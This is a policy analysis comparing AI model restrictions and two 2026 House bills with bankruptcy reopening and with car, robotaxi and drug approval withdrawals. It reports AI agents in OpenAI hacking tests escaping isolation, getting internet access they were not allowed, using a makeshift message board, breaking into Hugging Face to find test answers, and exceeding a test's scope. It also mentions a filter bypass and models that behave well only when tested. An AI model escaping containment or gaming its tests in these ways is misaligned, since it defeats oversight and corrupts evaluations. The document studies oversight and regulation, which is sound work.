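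OpenAI was meanwhile running hacking tests on several models with reduced safeguards. Around the day GPT-5.6 launched, AI agents in those tests escaped their isolated system. Over the next few days, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day.

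OpenAI (2026) initially attributed the break-in to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. After a longer investigation, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of it to the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

### Whether anyone revisited the clearance

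There is no public sign that the government reconsidered GPT-5.6 after the break-in. OpenAI said the incident did not affect the availability of its products. It hired outside investigators, tightened its internal controls and promised a review by its safety committees. On August 3, five senators wrote to the administration about its handling of both companies' models. Their letter mentions the break-in but no new government review of GPT-5.6 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Officials might have retested the model in private, since they had reportedly told the Commerce Department's testers to stop publishing their results.

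On August 3, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test that began on July 25. OpenAI said that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

OpenAI had announced that a model the government had just examined was involved in what the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident". That was a good reason to review the government's conclusions about the model. A bankruptcy judge would probably have reopened a case on comparable evidence.

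A fair second review might have corrected the finding about what GPT-5.6 could do and still left the model on sale. The break-in did not directly contradict OpenAI's June statement, because the targets were different and another model carried out most of it. The public version of GPT-5.6 also had safeguards that OpenAI had reduced for the test.

The break-in happened after the July 7 clearance, so OpenAI could not have disclosed it beforehand. But there had been warning signs. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On July 4, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. It links the earlier activity to research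 models it never meant to release.

That looks more like an honest failure to recognise a problem than concealment. But OpenAI did not say in its August account whether the officials testing GPT-5.6 heard about the outage. They would have had good reason to ask about it, because it concerned how well the company could contain its models during tests.

### Comparison with a motion to reopen

Nobody appears to have accused Anthropic of hiding what Fable 5 could do. The company had publicised the hacking abilities of Mythos and disclosed that the safeguards might fail. In bankruptcy terms, it had listed the asset and said its value was uncertain, much as Jeanie Adair did with the lawsuit her trustee later failed to take back. By that standard, Anthropic would have kept its permission to sell Fable 5.

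There is a good reason to give an AI regulator more discretion than Adair's trustee had. A lawsuit that goes to the wrong person costs creditors money, but a serious bypass could let strangers attack a hospital. A regulator may therefore need to suspend a model even if its developer described it honestly. It should still have to show that the danger is serious, which the government did not do publicly in June.

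Unlike someone reopening a bankruptcy case, Lutnick did not have to show cause first. He stopped the sale of the models and investigated afterwards. Anthropic then had to build a new filter, make commitments and persuade his department to let the models return. A developer may have to bear that burden in an emergency, but it could hardly prepare a defence in 90 minutes without knowing the details of the accusation.

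There was also no hearing. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other government departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing center. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the department's testing before launch had not raised significant concerns.

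Lutnick gave a different reason for his decision than officials gave in public. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, Reuters reported, while officials mostly talked about the bypass. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain how foreign military intelligence would use the models. He cited a rule about users from a specific group of countries but restricted nearly all foreigners.

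It is also unclear whether export law covers this kind of access. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by training its own model on enough of those answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal theory plausible but the facts contested. It also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

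Members of Congress asked for many of the protections that bankruptcy procedure already provides. In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick when his department had first raised its concerns, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when the model could return (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In August the five senators asked about notice, a chance to present technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. By then lawmakers were also proposing new powers to shut models down. POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described one such bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

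The order against Anthropic had no end date, and officials disagreed about what would end it. Sacks said the government wanted to lift it once the company fixed the bypass. Another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could work on the bypass, but it had no control over how quickly federal agencies secured their computers.

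## How other permits are treated when the applicant left something out

The Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 partly because there was no formal approval to withdraw. Regulators of cars, driverless taxis and medicines grant formal approvals, and they have long had legal powers to act when an approval turns out to be based on wrong or incomplete information.

### Volkswagen's certificates

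Every new car model sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which shows that the model meets federal pollution limits. The manufacturer tests the model in a laboratory and describes its design in an application. The application must list any software that changes how the pollution controls work and explain why the car needs it. Some of this software is legitimate, such as code that protects the engine during a cold start. Software that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without such a reason is called a "defeat device", and a car that has one is ineligible for a certificate.

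Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with a defeat device, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The device was software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the smaller-engined cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference when they measured emissions on the road. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it admitted using the device only when regulators would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

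On September 18, 2015, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. It did not need to revoke the certificates first because, in its view, a certificate covers only cars built the way the application describes. Volkswagen's applications had left out the software, so on that reading the company had been selling cars without a valid certificate. Section 554(d) of the Bankruptcy Code is similar, since closing a case does not release property the debtor never listed.

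The EPA could take this position without proving that anyone at Volkswagen meant to deceive it. Intent mattered for the criminal case, in which Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion. It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including some for customs fraud. The law at the time allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion in total.

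The owners had done nothing wrong, and the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* said their cars were still legal to drive and resell. Under the later settlements, many owners could sell their cars back to Volkswagen or wait for a repair. Regulators approved the repairs model by model between January 2017 and July 2018, and rejected one that Volkswagen proposed for some Passats. Many of the cars therefore kept polluting for years after the EPA declared that they should never have been on sale.

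This approach would suit an AI developer that deliberately trained a model to behave well whenever it recognised a test and left this out of its application, but it suits unknown capabilities much less well. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device and could have listed it, whereas developers don't write a model's capabilities one by one. A model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. If an approval covered only the capabilities in the file, a developer that had tested honestly in March could find a capability it had missed in June and learn that every sale in between had been illegal.

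### Cruise's driverless permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the state's utilities commission. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

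Cruise's representatives met DMV officials the next day. In its later order, the California DMV found that the representatives had not disclosed the second movement, which had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. According to the department's account in InsideEVs, the company also did not initially hand over all the video. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full recording.

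On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, effective immediately. Cruise said it would stop all its driverless cars in the city, KQED reported. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver, and it could apply again for the suspended permits once it had satisfied the department.

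The California DMV gave two main reasons for suspending Cruise's commercial permit. One was that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and the other was a rule that applies when a manufacturer has "misrepresented any information related to safety". That wording does not require the department to prove a deliberate lie. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV explained that the omission made it harder to evaluate the cars properly and in good time. The omission would have had the same effect if Cruise's staff had simply been confused about what they had shown.

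The suspension did more damage to Cruise than the fines that followed. Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned the next month. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the California utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over its reporting of the crash. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, and Cruise never restarted its driverless service.

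The undisclosed event happened after Cruise had received its permits, so the original applications might have been accurate. Rules for AI approvals would need to cover the same situation. Suppose the developer of the March model learns in June that the model can break into well-defended systems, and doesn't tell the regulator until August. The developer did not know this in March, so its file was honest and the omission excusable. But that does not excuse its later silence, which kept the regulator from doing its job for two months and would be a good reason to suspend the approval.

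### Waymo and the freeways

Three years later the same department restricted Waymo, Cruise's former rival, for reasons unrelated to disclosure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

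Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had made corrections and accepted restrictions. The DMV concluded that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from California's freeways from November 11, 2026. It added the ban as a condition of Waymo's permit for commercial service, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction also applies to Waymo's driverless-testing permit.

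Waymo's cars could still use city streets. The company then paused its freeway service in other states too, although California had no power to require this. It had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injuries.

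The DMV could look at what Waymo's cars had done and remove the part of the permit that seemed unsafe, without deciding whether Waymo had known about the problem or waiting for a serious crash. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problem. That gives the company a clearer way back than Anthropic had in June.

A regulator could narrow an AI approval in a similar way. If the March model turned out to be dangerous only when it worked for hours on a computer of its own, the regulator might forbid that use and leave the chat service running. Or it might limit the model to approved customers, as the government did with Mythos 5. But narrowing an approval works only if the developer can enforce the new limit. A car's software can reliably detect whether the car is on a freeway, but a filter can only estimate whether a programmer asking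 about a software flaw intends to fix it or exploit it. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 showed that such estimates can be wrong.

### The grounds for withdrawing a drug

Of the three industries, the drug industry has the most developed rules, which are found in American law. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. Section 505(e) of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), 21 U.S.C. 355(e), lists the findings that require the government to withdraw that approval, after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing.

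The government must withdraw a drug's approval if experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence, considered together with the original evidence, means that the drug is "not shown to be safe". The second finding is easier to make because officials need only show that the evidence no longer establishes that the drug is safe, not that the drug is dangerous. The new evidence can come from "tests by new methods", or from methods that nobody thought reasonably applicable at the time of approval. A company can therefore lose its approval even if it ran every test that anyone could have expected of it.

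The regulator must also withdraw approval if new information shows there is too little evidence that the drug works, or if the application contains "any untrue statement of a material fact". The Act does not require the false statement to be deliberate.

The FDA regulation *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (eCFR) has a separate provision for omissions. The agency may propose to withdraw approval if the company left out, without explanation, one of its own studies or other relevant information it had obtained. This rule is more lenient toward an honest applicant than section 554(d) is toward an honest debtor, because it covers only information the company had.

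All of these routes allow a hearing before the drug leaves the market. In an emergency, though, the health secretary can suspend an approval at once on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health", but must then promptly notify the company and offer an expedited hearing. The secretary cannot delegate this decision. The best-known use of the power was in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes drug that had caused deaths from a build-up of acid in the blood.

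### The Tavneos trial

In April 2026 the FDA proposed to withdraw its approval of Tavneos, a drug for a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels (Federal Register notice, 2026). The evidence that it works came from a single trial of 331 patients, run by the company ChemoCentryx.

Trials like this one are "blinded", meaning that the people judging the results do not know which patients received the drug. On November 5, 2019, after checking the data, the trial's contractor locked the database and told a few ChemoCentryx employees which treatment each patient had received. The first analysis found no statistically significant advantage for Tavneos in keeping the disease in remission for a year. If the drug had been no better than the standard treatment, a difference at least as large as the one observed would have occurred by chance about 10 percent of the time, which was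 above the trial's limit of 5 percent.

On November 9, one senior employee wrote to another, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here." The contractor checked the data again and found nothing wrong. The two employees then searched the unblinded records for patients whose classification they could challenge, and picked out nine. A consultant calculated that the result would become significant if five of the Tavneos patients were reclassified as in remission.

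The trial's chief adjudicator, who did not know which treatment the patients had received, reclassified exactly that number. The contractor locked the database a second time on November 20, and the new analysis gave a figure of about 1 percent. ChemoCentryx submitted only this second result. The FDA was worried about this kind of bias and later asked when the unblinding had happened. In its answer, the company mentioned only the November 20 lock.

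The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021, against the advice of its primary review team. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx the following year. The first analysis came to light only in May 2025, in an expert's report for shareholders who were suing ChemoCentryx. As with lawsuits that debtors fail to list, people with money at stake found what the official reviewer had missed.

Amgen confirmed the main facts but argued that the changes had corrected errors. A data-entry mistake did cause one of the nine patients to be misclassified. But the employees looked mainly for mistakes that had counted against the drug, and the three patients they chose from the comparison group could not have affected the one-year result. The FDA also argues that reanalysing the trial cannot rescue it, because each further attempt raises the odds of a positive result by chance.

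An AI developer could mislead a regulator in much the same way. It might run a hacking test, see the model succeed, find reasons to disqualify the successful attempts and report only the number of successes left. The reasons might be good, but a regulator could judge them only if the developer had to report the counts from both before and after the disqualifications.

The FDA relies on two separate grounds, the lack of evidence that Tavneos works and the untrue statements in the application. Neither depends on whether Amgen knew about the first analysis when it bought the company. The agency also argues that letting a company keep a drug on sale while it tries to repair evidence it manipulated would give other applicants a reason to deceive the FDA.

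### The price of a hearing

The FDA learned of the problem in 2025 and sent Amgen its first questions that July. In January 2026 it asked the company to withdraw the drug voluntarily, and Amgen refused, according to *FDA weighs pulling Amgen drug* in Becker's Hospital Review. The April notice gave Amgen until June 1 to request a hearing and until June 29 to submit its evidence. To get a hearing, the company has to identify a genuine dispute about important facts. Otherwise, the FDA's commissioner can rule against it based on the written submissions alone.

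Tavneos stays on the market until a final decision. Sales rose 36 percent from a year earlier to $150 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Amgen (2026), so the company has little reason to hurry. The delay may be harming patients. The FDA counted 76 cases of liver injury in people taking the drug, and eight of those patients died. It considered the drug a probable cause in four cases and a possible cause in the other 72. But patients have few alternatives, and many tolerate the usual steroids badly.

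European regulators moved much faster once they knew of the problem. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *EU Finalizes Tavneos Withdrawal as European Commission Confirms Data Integrity Findings* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) learned of it in January 2026, and the European Commission revoked the drug's authorisation on August 4. The EMA had concluded that the trial data were "incorrect and misleading", and its experts heard from patients and doctors before recommending the revocation.

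The Europeans also planned for people who were already taking Tavneos. According to the Italian Medicines Agency (2026), doctors were not to start new patients on it, and were to move existing patients to other treatments and monitor their livers until they stopped taking it. A regulator withdrawing an AI model could similarly close it to new customers first and give a hospital that depends on it time to switch. The delay would make little sense if criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals, but many discoveries will be less urgent.

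| Case | Did the regulator have to prove intent? | Speed | Hearing | People already using the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Only for the criminal charges | Formal accusation within weeks of the company's admission; repairs until 2018 | A court case, which the company settled | Could keep driving; many could later sell back or repair the car |
| Cruise | No | Suspension 22 days after the crash | None before the suspension | Lost the service |
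| Waymo | No | Restriction took effect six days before the public announcement | None reported before the restriction | Lost freeway trips but kept city ones |
| Tavneos in the United States | No | Proposal 11 months after the expert's report; no decision by early August 2026 | Available before withdrawal if the facts are in dispute | Can stay on the drug in the meantime |

None of these regulators had to prove intent before restricting the product, though intent affected the punishment, as it does in bankruptcy. The European Commission's power to restrict an AI model does not depend on fault either.

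### If the developer did not know

Suppose the June researchers succeeded only with software released in May, after the approval. Drug law suits this case best, because it treats a new testing method as a reason to reconsider an approval, not as evidence of wrongdoing. The regulator would weigh the June result together with the March file and give the developer a chance to respond, for instance by showing that the attack works only with the safeguards off.

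The rule on untrue statements would need more care. If the March file stated that the model "cannot break into well-defended systems", the June result showed this to be false, and under the drug law's wording the developer's honesty would be no defence. If the file stated that the model had failed all ten attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, it would still be true. A strict rule would therefore encourage developers to report what they tested instead of making broad claims. It might also encourage them to say as little as possible, unless the regulator specified which tests to report. The FDA's rule on omissions would help, because a developer would have to disclose a worrying result it already had but could not be penalised for omitting one that did not yet exist.

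Speed is harder to get right. A process as slow as the one for Tavneos would leave a dangerous model on sale for more than a year, and its developer might have replaced it by then. A suspension like Cruise's takes effect the same day, but it can ruin a company before anyone has tested the evidence. The emergency power in drug law is a reasonable compromise for a serious hacking capability, because the government can act first and the hearing follows quickly. For a less serious capability, a restriction like Waymo's would usually be enough.

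The FDA approves a drug for the particular uses on its label, so it can later assess whether the drug is still safe for those uses. General-purpose AI models lack such a defined set of uses, since people use the same model to write wedding speeches, translate contracts and look for flaws in a bank's software. A regulator would have no clear standard for judging the new evidence unless the original approval specified the uses and users it covered and the safeguards it required.

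## Two bills that would let the US government reopen a safety finding

The two main bills before the House of Representatives would give officials new powers over an AI model that turns out to be more dangerous than people thought. No US agency approves AI models the way the FDA approves drugs, and neither bill would change that. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed outside assessors would judge how well the largest developers control their models' risks. An assessor who later decided that a judgment no longer held would have a week to report it, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident. Members introduced both bills on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

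### What the assessor decides

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would require an outside assessor only for "very large" developers, meaning companies that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The assessor would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

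The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. These would be adequate if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines that as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

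A favourable report would therefore be a finding about how well a company manages its risks, not permission to sell a model. The company could release a model without waiting for the next report.

After receiving each assessment report, the developer would tell the assessor how it planned to fix any problems, and the assessor would give an opinion on the plan. The developer would then send the Under Secretary a "post-assessment report" within 30 days of receiving the assessment report. Officials could later check what the developer had told them, as with a debtor's schedules.

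### Reopening the finding

Section 5(i) of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to section 350(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a court reopen a closed case. Section 5(i) applies when an assessor determines, "in light of new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes", that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. It also applies if the recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or if a developer's statement in a post-assessment report has become inaccurate or materially misleading.

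Suppose an assessor had found the safeguards on the March model adequate. In June, researchers show that the model can break into well-defended systems, and on June 10 the assessor concludes that the finding no longer holds. If everyone takes all the time allowed, the process runs as follows.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| June 13 | If the danger is imminent, the assessor refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary |
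| June 17 | The assessor sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| June 24 | The developer tells the assessor what it has done or will do |
| July 1 | The assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| July 8 | The developer sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary |

These deadlines are short, but the first two start when the assessor reaches a conclusion, not when the researchers make their discovery. The bill does not limit how long the assessor can take.

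The developer might also learn of the capability first. It would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but that term covers events such as stolen model weights or a loss of control, not the discovery of a new capability. It would also have to open its records to the assessor on request and, about every three months, summarise its assessments of the risks from its internal use of models. A developer could comply with all of this and still not disclose the June result for weeks, unless the assessor asked or new regulations required it to.

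The researchers could not force a review either. They could write to the developer or the assessor, but neither would have to reopen the finding. In bankruptcy, a creditor who moves to reopen a case gets a ruling from a judge. The Under Secretary, however, could order an extra assessment at any time.

The assessor would have a strong reason to act. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. A bankruptcy trustee who misses an asset in a case that pays a small flat fee rarely risks that much. However, the developer would choose its own assessor, and might prefer one that was slow to revise its findings. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

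A supplemental report would undo only the finding. The developer would have to say what it intended to do, but the bill itself does not order it to make the fixes or stop selling the model. The regulations might require corrective action. The public might not hear about the report, because the duty to publish covers only the regular assessments.

### Penalties for misstatements

Section 5(i) applies to a statement that has become inaccurate, even if the developer believed it. Separately, a developer that makes a "material misrepresentation or omission" in a post-assessment report could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation.

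The bill treats the public report on each new model more leniently than it treats post-assessment reports. A developer violates the public reporting rule only if it "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or gives a false impression, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty for post-assessment reports includes neither the word "knowingly" nor the exemption. Courts might read a similar requirement into "misrepresentation", but as written, an honest developer seems to take a greater risk when it reports to the government than when it reports to the public. That could discourage it from volunteering doubtful results, the ones a later reviewer would most want to see.

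### The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. This power covers any developer that has trained a model above the computing threshold, including one too small to need an assessor, and it extends to models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could restrict particular users, uses or means of access, much as California took Waymo off the freeways but not the streets.

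This test does not depend on concealment, so the Secretary could suspend a model whose developer had disclosed everything. A developer that lied about a less dangerous capability would face penalties but could keep selling the model.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing and, promptly afterwards, give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

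If a provisional order took effect on July 1, the developer would have until July 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse after 45 days, on August 15, or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the facts behind it. A final order issued on August 15 would lapse on November 13. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

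Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met or the imminent risk had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Anthropic had no such terms in June. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

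Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed it. But this rule would apply only to restrictions imposed because of such a risk. The June letter to Anthropic cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary might argue that a similar letter fell outside section 8.

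### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to be able to stop their models and would let the government order them to do so. It contains no safety finding to reopen. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored it.

To be covered, a company would have to operate a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would not be covered, though the Homeland Security Secretary would update the definitions every year. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) reproduces a news report that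 gives the same dollar figures but omits the condition about offering the system to others.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

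The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. One such incident is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others include a model interfering with a lawful order to shut it down, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

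Concealing a capability would also count if the model hid it from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, but not if the developer hid it from the government.

The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, which weakens the sponsors' case for it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Fable 5. The break-in began during a hacking test, so a company could argue that the exception applied, although the government could reply that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped. Fable 5 had caused no publicly known incident of these kinds. The sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Fable 5, but their bill would probably not have given the government a better tool.

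The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not assign the burden of proof.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, which would help a reviewer who later needed to retest that exact version.

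The penalties are up to $2 million for each day a company violates the Act, and up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the higher figure as a maximum "per violation". A company that defied an emergency order for ten days could owe $200 million under the bill, whereas the Examiner's wording suggests it might owe $20 million.

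If Congress passed both bills as written, they might conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar other restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law authorizing them expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference.

| Part of the bills | Bankruptcy counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed assessor | Trustee | The developer hires the assessor; the government appoints the trustee |
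| Post-assessment report | Schedules | It describes the assessor's findings and the developer's response, not everything its models can do |
| Supplemental report under section 5(i) | Motion to reopen | The assessor must file it; no judge decides whether to allow it |
| Penalties for misstatements | Revocation of the discharge | The developer pays a fine but keeps its other legal protections |
| Section 8 emergency order | None close | It depends on danger, not on what someone left out |
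| Kill Switch duty to preserve weights and records | Duty to hand over records | It begins only after an emergency order |

### Who decides, and who has to prove the danger

Under both AI bills, a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss would decide whether to suspend a model, whereas a bankruptcy judge who reopens a case has no stake in the result.

That worries Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress. He imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. He suggests disclosure, court review, and letting Congress override any restriction, whatever law the government used to impose it. He calls both bills "early attempts" to deal with some of these problems.

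The FRONTIER Act meets some of his demands. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. But Congress would have no special power to override them. The Secretary would decide the developer's challenge to a provisional order, or could appoint the officer who ran the hearing. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales without an independent decision on the evidence. The Kill Switch Act has fewer safeguards overall, but a company could go to court as soon as it received an order.

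A secretary may have good reason to act first, since the evidence may be classified and an attack on hospitals could be over before a judge had read the papers. But that does not justify keeping judges out for 45 days. In ordinary civil cases, an emergency order that a federal court issues without notice to the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. A similar limit would let the Secretary stop a model the same day and still give the developer an early hearing before someone independent.

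The burden of proof matters just as much. Under drug law, the government can withdraw a product that is no longer shown to be safe. Requiring AI developers to prove safety would let an official keep nearly any advanced model off the market. A developer could almost never prove that its model lacked a dangerous capability, because success rates on hacking tasks were still rising at the largest budgets AISI tried. The requirement still has some appeal, since the developer has the model, the test logs and the engineers.

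At the hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind it and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill does not define that phrase, and it may be a low standard. If the developer challenged a final order in court, the burden would effectively shift to the developer, because the judge could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company's request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary does not respond within five days, so in practice the company would have to persuade the government to change its mind.

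The government should have to prove the danger if it can get the evidence. If it couldn't, a developer could withhold access to the model and then object that the Secretary had proved nothing. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by giving assessors access to the largest developers' systems and records, with fines for refusing. Smaller developers would have no assessor, but the Secretary could suspend their models.

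### Is the danger threshold too high?

Some safety advocates want Congress to go further. A safety group said the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act but said that "more work is needed" to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction.

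The word "imminent" could also make it harder to act on less dramatic dangers. The June researchers might prove that the March model can break into hospital networks without showing that anyone is about to use it to do so. The assessor could withdraw its favourable finding, but the Secretary might have no power to suspend the model until an attack seemed close. An attack that injured 30 patients would fall below the casualty threshold. By comparison, the FDA can act against a drug without a minimum number of deaths.

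On the other hand, a low threshold would make political misuse easier. Anthropic argued in June that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. That argument might not carry much weight even under the FRONTIER Act's high threshold, because the exception for publicly available information does not take into account what other AI models can provide.

The Kill Switch Act sets uneven thresholds. Ten deaths is a high bar for a power meant to prevent disasters, because officials would have to wait for one to happen. But the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" could include a coding assistant that ignored an instruction not to touch a bank's live database. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which would limit the response to a minor one, but officials would have a lot of discretion over what counted.

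### Supporters and developers

Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to his office. Part of the appeal to developers would be relief from state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill aims to replace rules like those in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, audits and incident reports. State attorneys general could still enforce many of the federal duties.

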